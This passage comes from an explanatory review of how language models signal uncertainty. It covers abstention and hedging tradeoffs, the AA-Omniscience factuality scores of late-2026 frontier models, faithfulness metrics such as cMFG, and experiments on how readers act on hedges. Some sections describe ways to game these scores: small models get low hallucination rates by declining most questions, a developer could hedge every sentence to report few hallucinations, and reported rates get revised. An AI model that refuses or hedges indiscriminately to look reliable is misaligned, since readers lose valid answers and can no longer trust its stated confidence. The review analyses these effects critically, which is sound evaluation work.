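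Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew the confidence values for correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results from real models. They then corrected the values until the calibration error was only about 0.014, so that any remaining loss of correct answers would come from weak discrimination. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was 0.71. Reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

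The 5% is a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. About 36% of questions would still get a right answer and 5% a wrong one, so roughly one in eight of the answers that users saw would be wrong. Reducing that to one in twenty would mean discarding far more of the valid answers, about 97% with the same two distributions, although this figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions at the very top of the confidence range.

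The curve also applies when the model hedges every answer below the threshold instead of withholding it. The 52% of valid answers that would have been lost are kept, but each has an unnecessary hedge. At this level of discrimination, a system that lets only 5% of questions end in an unhedged error must hedge about half of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues still prefer hedging to abstention, since the user at least gets the information.

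Better discrimination reduces the share of valid answers lost. Yona and colleagues estimate the loss at about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Most of the signals they reviewed reach only 0.70 to 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Meyer and colleagues report 0.956 on trivia, which is above 0.95, but that test had only nine wrong answers.

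AUROC alone doesn't determine these losses, because systems with the same AUROC can have quite different curves. For example, a model that gets 75 of 100 questions right could have either of two confidence signals. An *error-spotting* signal gives 10 of the 25 wrong answers a low value and all other answers the same high value. A *truth-spotting* signal gives 30 of the 75 right answers a high value and all other answers the same low value. Both have an AUROC of 0.7.

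| Errors allowed | Right answers lost with error-spotting | Right answers lost with truth-spotting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 of 75 | 18 of 75 |
| 5 | 50 of 75 | 36 of 75 |

(Where answers are tied, the table assumes that the system withholds some of them at random.) A general chatbot might do better with error-spotting, which removes the worst answers without losing correct ones. Truth-spotting would suit a medical service that can tolerate very few errors. This is why Yona and colleagues advise against relying on either AUROC or ECE. They ask researchers who report fewer errors to show that their method keeps more right answers at the same error rate, because otherwise the model may just be refusing more. They also want tests of side effects, since a model trained to decline questions about obscure facts may become evasive about well-known ones.

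### Scores for answering and abstaining

Many factuality benchmarks collect no confidence values. They record whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. These results give one point on the model's utility-error curve, and the benchmarks then reduce that point to a single score. The choice of score determines how readily the top-scoring model abstains.

Two common choices are F1 and a net score. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by a benchmarking company, uses a net score. It also reports a *hallucination rate*, defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.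 Applied to the 100-answer example, these scores give:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 | 0.68 | 36 | 100% |
| Decline at 50% | 58 | 22 | 20 | 0.64 | 36 | 52% |
| Answer only at 90% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.53 | 30 | 17% |

F1 rewards answering every question. Under the net score, a right answer gains exactly what a wrong one loses, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and makes no difference at exactly 50%. That threshold may suit a pub quiz, but it is much too low for a question about a drug dose. The hallucination rate rewards declining, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

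### Frontier models in late 2026

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the AA-Omniscience ranking with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than the about 9% that it declined or only partly answered.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so at most 4% of all their responses were wrong. Their accuracy can't have been much above 65%, or their net scores would have placed them among the top three. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. If one wrong answer cancelled out five right ones, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 5 × 12 = 19, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate could beat that by getting a third of the questions right.

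The low rate doesn't prove that Gemini 4 is good at distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a ranking by Artificial Analysis from about September put the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. Models of that size can't store many facts and presumably got low rates by declining most questions. To learn how many correct answers Gemini 4 withheld, a tester would have to make it answer the questions it declined and grade the results.

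Top net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 33 by about April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 by about September, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The October revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's score of 67 probably understates the improvement. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise, because average net scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions when the revised version launched.

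Most of the recent gain seems to come from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly, or 73% of those it didn't get right. For Fable 5.2 that share fell to about 57%, so it did get better at declining to answer. But if the share had stayed at 73%, its higher accuracy would still have raised its net score to about 64. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but it fits Yona and colleagues' view that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, with less progress in recognising the limits of their knowledge.

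A change in how often a model abstains can also leave its net score almost unchanged. Anthropic reported on 1 September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 seems to have a lower threshold for answering but much the same utility-error curve. Reporting only its extra right answers or only its extra errors would be accurate but incomplete.

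Developers' own figures need similar care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, the listed hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra's lead over Sol changed only from 8 percentage points to 7.4, so the comparison between the models was much more stable than either rate. Comparing these rates with Artificial Analysis' also requires checking what each one divides by. In the 100-answer example, 32 errors are 32% of all answers and 100% of the responses that weren't correct.

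All these results concern whether a model answers, and none of them yields an ECE, a Brier score or an AUROC. The age-guessing test described earlier is a more direct check on stated percentages, and in it Claude Fable 5's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Experts who tried Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology research tasks noticed a related weakness, though their judgement came without percentages to score. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's verdict that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was.

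AA-Omniscience also has no category for hedged answers. A wrong date presumably counts the same whether or not the model puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of it, so a model can't improve its score by hedging well.

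## Scoring hedging words against the model's confidence

Most answers don't include a percentage, so a test that rewards good hedging has to convert the wording into a number. Researchers estimate how sure each claim sounds and compare that with how consistently the model makes the claim. The resulting faithfulness score falls when a model hedges claims it always repeats or doesn't hedge claims it makes only some of the time.

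### From wording to numbers

The usual method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). It first splits an answer into claims, because one answer can state some claims firmly and hedge others. For example, an answer might state Barack Obama's occupation flatly but put "I think" before his birth year.

A second language model, the judge, then estimates each claim's decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, using scored examples in its prompt. Some earlier work recorded only whether a claim had a hedge, which put "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" in the same category.

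For intrinsic confidence, the researchers put the question to the model 20 more times, and the judge counted the new answers that contradicted the claim:

conf(*A*) = 1 − (answers that contradict *A*) / (all repeated answers)

This count treats compatible answers as agreement. If half of a model's answers are "Honolulu, Hawaii" and the other half are "Hawaii", its confidence is 1. Semantic entropy would put the two answers in separate groups and indicate uncertainty.

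Judges are better at spotting contradictions than at rating decisiveness. Yona, Aharoni and Geva found a correlation of 0.97 between the judge's confidence scores and scores based on their own labels. They also reported that its decisiveness ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people read common hedges. But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2024 setup on 300 short answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between its decisiveness ratings and human ratings. The paper's own judge and prompt reached 0.67. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), a newer judge reached 0.88 on short texts. Differences of a few hundredths between models' scores therefore mean little, especially in the older results.

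Longer answers are harder to score because the model may include different details each time it answers. *MetaFaith* counts an answer that neither supports nor contradicts a claim as half a contradiction. A detail that no other answer mentions would therefore get a confidence of 0.5, even if the model would confirm it whenever asked.

### The faithfulness formula

The score for an answer is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

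faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*Aᵢ*) − conf(*Aᵢ*)|

Here *n* is the number of claims. Suppose a model tells a reader where a little-known painter was born and when she died. Of 20 repeated answers, 19 are consistent with the birthplace and 10 with the year of death, so its confidence is 0.95 in the first claim and 0.5 in the second. The model could word the two claims in four ways:

| Wording | Decisiveness of birthplace | Decisiveness of year | Average gap | Faithfulness |
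|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge only the year | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Hedge both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Hedge neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Hedge only the birthplace | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

Selective hedging scores highest by a wide margin. Hedging the wrong claim scores lower than not hedging at all but still above 0.5, so a score of 0.7 or 0.8 is less impressive than it looks.

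The formula gives missing and unnecessary hedges the same weight. Hedging the birthplace unnecessarily produces a gap of 0.45, and leaving the year unhedged produces a gap of 0.5. For a drug dose, a missing hedge could do far more harm than an unnecessary one, and a developer would have to add weights to reflect that.

### Balancing the score across confidence levels

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers favours models that are usually confident. A claim without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals the model's confidence in it. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8 without ever hedging.

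Yona, Aharoni and Geva corrected for this with *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. It sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then averages the ten results:

cMFG = (1/10) Σ (average faithfulness in bin *b*)

Each confidence level has equal weight, so answers at 0.3 confidence count as much in total as answers at 0.9, however few answers fall at either level. A model that states every answer without hedging scores 0.5, the average confidence across the levels. The researchers use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence.

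That baseline fits flat wording, but other wording that ignores confidence can score higher. If every claim has the same decisiveness *d* and confidence is spread evenly within the bins, then

cMFG = 1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²] / 2

This gives 0.5 when *d* = 1 and 0.75 when *d* = 0.5. A model that attached the same strong hedge to every claim would beat every result in the 2024 paper. Expected calibration error can reward uniform hedging in the same way, so it helps to check separately whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

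The score also becomes unreliable when some bins are empty. If all ten bins contain answers, even the worst possible wording scores at least about 0.2, because the gap can only be close to 1 when confidence is close to 0 or 1. A lower score means some bins were empty.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions, one of which focused on obscure people and works. When prompted only for a short answer, the models never hedged, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on the obscure questions to 0.70, but adding four worked examples lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4 Turbo did best with the examples, at 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

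These prompts sometimes changed the answer as well as its wording. One model named Harold Pinter, without hedging, when asked who wrote the film *The Dress*. When the prompt included the worked examples, it wrote that it believed the screenwriter was "probably Alex van Warmerdam", which is correct. All these models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*MetaFaith*, which also proposes a prompting method, tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of the tested prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, though this comparison slightly favors the prompts because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the scores. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and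 0.23, so the models hedged more, but not much more selectively.

Some of the lowest scores in *MetaFaith* are hard to interpret. Two models scored 0.00 on a hallucination detection test, which can't happen when all ten bins contain answers. The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. Two such methods reduced cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. Many of these scores are below 0.2, so the drop may partly reflect confidence values bunched at one end of the scale.

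To address this problem, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) introduced cMFG\*, a revised score that covers only the range of confidence a model actually uses. Even with *MetaFaith*'s prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. All three models have since been superseded. Yona and colleagues likewise reported in 2026 that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on the original cMFG, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

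On the revised scale, the score for flat wording depends on the model. If a model's confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, stating everything flatly scores about 0.8. Gani and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 0.91 on olympiad mathematics, with an average decisiveness of 0.97 and an average confidence of 0.94. The score is weak evidence of how well the model hedges, because it was nearly always confident and worded its answers decisively.

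Gani and colleagues also showed that the score depends on how researchers estimate confidence. They scored individual steps in the long reasoning that some models write before answering. They estimated confidence from the network's hidden states, from token probabilities, and by resampling each step ten times to see whether the model wrote something consistent. DeepSeek-R1-8B averaged 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66 with these three estimates, and QwQ-32B averaged 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67, so DeepSeek's model scored higher with the first two and slightly lower with the third.

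Reasoning training can also produce unnecessary hedges. After one version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on long reasoning texts, its decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. But its confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its outputs contained more expressions of doubt and more self-corrections, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

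### Whether a model uses each hedge consistently

These scores judge a hedge by how people would read it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests a weaker requirement, that a model use each hedge consistently for the same level of confidence. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, the word could still be useful to a reader who knew this.

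For each hedge, they calculated its *marker internal confidence*, the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge:

MIC(*E*) = (1/*S*) Σ conf(*s*), over the *S* sentences that contain hedge *E*

The study covered 13 models and 11 datasets. The researchers prompted the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, which let them compare unhedged sentences with hedged ones.

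Within a dataset, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's confidence on new questions with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Applying that average to a different dataset raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. For most models, the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. Someone who learned what a model's "I think" means in easy trivia could therefore misread it in a harder subject.

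Different hedges also had similar average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest prediction errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its standard deviation was only 8% of the mean, and confidence is easy to predict when it varies so little between hedges.

The order of the hedges looked more reliable at first. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by confidence and compared the rankings across datasets. The correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Most of that agreement disappeared when they removed unhedged sentences, as these examples show:

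| Model | Ranking correlation with unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Except for Qwen3-1.7B, these models distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences much more consistently than one hedge from another. A model's "probably" therefore may not reflect more confidence than its "possibly".

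A model could score quite well with only two levels of decisiveness. If it stated claims flatly when its confidence was above 0.75 and otherwise used a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5, its cMFG would be about 0.81, higher than the typical range for leading models. Much of those models' shortfall must therefore come from hedging the wrong claims, which a larger vocabulary of hedges wouldn't fix.

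### Putting a known probability into words

A model could also hedge badly because it can't match words to probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step separately by supplying the probabilities. Nine models received simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer, each consisting of 100 estimates of the same probability. The models chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of another seven for how certain the forecast was.

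The researchers scored whether the phrases rose with the numbers, and deducted points for phrases a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same forecast. Its phrases were also close to the probability ranges experts assign them, with an average error of 0.08. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78.

For the certainty of the forecast, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly alternated between middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words.

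These low scores may make the models look worse than they are. The simulated forecasts were all fairly precise, with standard deviations from less than 1 to about 7 percentage points, so using only a few phrases for them could be reasonable. Measuring uncertainty by variance instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

The likelihood result matters more for hedging individual claims, because it shows that at least one model can translate a given probability into a suitable phrase. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would choose phrases that match its own confidence when nobody gives it a number.

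### Unprompted hedges and wrong answers

Several of the studies above explicitly told models to express uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how the hedges that models use without such an instruction relate to whether their answers are correct. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. The models answered a complete version of each question and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

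The researchers coded 75.3% of the wrong answers as having no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But using the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56, close to chance.

These percentages imply that the models hedged about 200 of their 1,169 answers. A reader who checked only those 200 would find about 128 errors, miss about 390 others, and check about 72 answers that were already correct. Missing hedges were therefore much more common than unnecessary ones.

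When a detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. They hedged 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models stated their assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions, so a reader usually couldn't tell that the model had guessed.

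The results may not carry over to the best commercial models, because the study didn't include any. The researchers also turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Results varied considerably even among the five models tested, with unhedged errors ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The labelling is a bigger concern. The researchers put plain statements in the same category as weak hedges such as "likely" and "generally", so some of the "unhedged" errors contained a qualifier. Two raters scored the answers, but only 600 of the 5,620 responses in the full study had scores from both. Their agreement on wording was initially modest (0.498, where 1 is perfect) and reached 1.0 only after they reread the definitions and rescored the wording. They had also marked many requests for clarification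 as wrong answers. After the scoring, the researchers corrected 247 labels in an AI-assisted review. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broad finding that most errors had no clear warning.

Sadi and colleagues planned to ask the questions repeatedly but didn't. Their results therefore can't show how many unhedged errors were confident and how many were guesses that better wording could have marked.

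### Matching the model's confidence or the truth

Sadi and colleagues compare wording with the truth, while faithfulness scores measure how closely the wording matches the model's own confidence. The same sentence can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If all 20 repeated answers give the same wrong birth year for a painter, a flat statement of that year is perfectly faithful but doesn't warn the reader. Adding a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5 would help the reader but halve the faithfulness score.

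Yona, Aharoni and Geva give two reasons to match hedging words to the model's confidence rather than to the truth. First, matching them to the truth requires a model to tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones. If it can't, the only calibrated option is to hedge everything equally, which makes the hedges useless. Confidence is in principle always available to the model. Second, they imagine a model that has learned a conspiracy theory from its training data and is very sure of it. They regard hedging the claim heavily as untruthful, because it would misrepresent the model's internal state.

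The first argument is strongest when a model has no useful signal about its errors. In practice, most confidence signals do better than guesswork, so a truth-based system could hedge some claims more than others. It would have to hedge equally only among claims that the signal can't separate. How to judge the conspiracy example depends on what a hedge is for. Someone auditing the model needs an accurate report of its confidence, but a reader who wants to know whether the theory is true would be better off with the hedge.

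Yona and colleagues add that when a model's wording is faithful, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one.

On this basis, they propose using *hallucination* only for errors "delivered without appropriate qualification". A wrong date with a suitable hedge would count as a hypothesis for the reader to check. This definition is useful because it lets an unsure model offer a hedged answer instead of withholding it to avoid a hallucination.

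The narrower definition also makes it easier to lower a hallucination rate without improving the model. A developer could make the model hedge every sentence and report almost no hallucinations, even if it made as many false claims as before. Yona and colleagues rule this out by requiring each hedge to match the model's confidence in that claim. Any report that uses their definition should therefore also give the total error rate and the share of correct answers that are hedged.

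A perfectly faithful model would still hallucinate under this definition, because it would state errors without hedging when it was confident in them. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and arguing that only more knowledge can remove them. Faithful wording is meant to complement work on accuracy by addressing the errors the model is unsure about.

Using confidence as the target still leaves two problems. Gani and colleagues' results show that different estimates of confidence can disagree about the same text, so a developer has to decide which one the words should match. Training can also change the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues note that standard training after the initial stage tends to make models more overconfident. If training made a model repeat one answer more consistently, unhedged wording would become more faithful even if the answer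 were no more likely to be right.

The choice of target also affects which shortcuts are acceptable. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn, for example, to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without using its internal confidence. That would be unfaithful even when the hedges look right, but it could still be useful to readers, because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects.

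*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) scores an answer by estimating how confident its wording would make different readers, then measuring how much the truth would surprise them. A false answer scores worse if nearly all readers would be sure of it than if its wording would leave them divided. The paper also calls this faithfulness, which is confusing because its standard is whether the answer is correct.

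For a system that answers the public, the truth is a better final target than the model's confidence, because readers use hedges to decide which claims to rely on. Faithfulness is still a useful test of whether the model's wording reflects its own doubt, and it doesn't require an answer key. But a developer shouldn't remove a justified warning to improve the faithfulness score. If records show that a model gets 40% of questions about a certain kind of drug interaction wrong, it should hedge its answers on that subject even when all 20 repeated answers agree.

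## How readers interpret hedges and act on them

A hedge helps readers when they take it to mean roughly what the writer meant and then check the right claims. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists were trying to define hedging words long before chatbots existed. Recent experiments with AI answers show that hedges can make people warier without making them better at spotting errors.

### What people take probability words to mean

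In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

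Kent later proposed a fixed scale in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, similarly defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. A "very likely" event is therefore also "likely", but an ordinary reader would probably assume that a writer who chose "likely" could not justify a stronger term.

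A fixed scale makes writers consistent, but readers may not know the scale or may ignore it. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on people in 24 countries. Readers placed the probability phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their readings closer to the official meanings. A chatbot could do the same by writing "likely (66–100%)", though few people would want to read many sentences like that.

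Even a single reader takes a typical phrase to cover a fairly wide range of probabilities. Terranova and colleagues chose 80 answers in each of seven languages, written by GPT-5 mini with varying degrees of certainty. Native speakers gave a lower and an upper bound for the probability the model seemed to assign to each answer. The average gap between the bounds was 23 percentage points in English and ranged from 22 in Italian to 29 in Hindi.

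Readers also disagreed with each other, sometimes so much that their ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap. The researchers had excluded people who gave very low values to confident phrases or very high values to doubtful ones, so disagreement among all readers is probably larger. With only seven to ten readers per language, the averages are rough. But the spread is a good reason to treat a decisiveness of 0.7 as an average over readers who may disagree widely.

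### Words and percentages

A percentage gives readers a specific number, but they may still misunderstand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer matched its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

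These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean a 15% risk of error might look up a drug dose, while someone who takes it to mean the AI has already checked the dose probably won't.

The researchers then compared formats in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of each answer were wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a high- or low-confidence label, the same message in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

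Labels earned the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, but the gap was only about 0.13 standard deviations. The stated level of confidence also mattered little. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Anyone who took 30% at face value should have thought the answer was probably wrong, so most people must have relied mainly on something else, such as how plausible the answer looked.

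When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust then depended overwhelmingly on correctness, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. Readers who know whether an answer is right no longer need an indicator, so the small effect of indicators before the reveal is stronger evidence against them. But the experiment may understate their effect in practice, because participants saw a single answer and didn't have to make a decision with it.

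### Plain statements read as confident ones

Readers responded much more strongly to wording when they had no other information to judge by. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people each saw 106 trivia questions about capital cities they were unlikely to know. They saw only the start of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening had a strengthener, and equally often when it was plain, such as "The answer is…". When the opening had a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

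This supports the practice of scoring an unhedged claim as highly decisive, since readers will take even a plain guess as a confident answer.

Three more groups of 25 saw complete answers and learned the result of each choice. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored zero. In one group, every strengthener came with a right answer and every hedge with a wrong one, and people made the better choice 97% of the time. In another, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. People relied on those errors 73% of the time, and their choices remained worse than the first group's after those errors stopped. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so the 97% may be somewhat too high.

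The wording of a model's ordinary answers often leaves out information the model has about how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared models' internal confidence with readers' estimates of whether the answers were right. According to a 2025 summary from UC Irvine, the researchers' university, 301 Americans each judged answers to 40 academic and professional questions. When readers saw the models' standard explanations, their estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence, mostly because they trusted the answers too much.

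Next, the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, using "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose and fell with these phrases. Even with only three levels of wording, the estimates became better calibrated, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, even when the extra text didn't make answers more accurate, so length can work a little like a strengthener. A developer who adds a hedge but also lengthens the explanation may cancel part of the hedge's effect.

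### Lower trust and better detection

If a hedge makes people reject more answers, they may be catching more errors or just rejecting more of everything. To tell which, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

In the best-known experiment on hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other.

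| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. When asked why the AI was uncertain, people who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limits, while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This fits the earlier distinction between a model that lacks knowledge and a field that is unsettled.

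The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge. The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, but they encouraged people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their caution seems to have spread to unhedged answers. When an unhedged AI answer was wrong, this group got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

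General wariness helped here because the AI was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects held for other systems, hedges placed at random would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57%. Both thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis and ignore the effect on unhedged answers. Still, to help readers of a mostly accurate chatbot, hedges would need to be placed much better than at random.

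In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested placement directly. (They mistakenly describe the earlier experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy.) They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a pattern and an AI picks the matching pieces from a set of 24. The person can't see which piece the AI chose, and a description such as "the pink piece" may fit several.

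The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who decided whether to accept each move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. The first of five groups saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the person's description. The second also saw a precise description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth saw that description with hedges added to some messages. For the third group, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the fourth, they added hedges where the model's stated beliefs were most spread out. The fifth group saw the original messages and the board.

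| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
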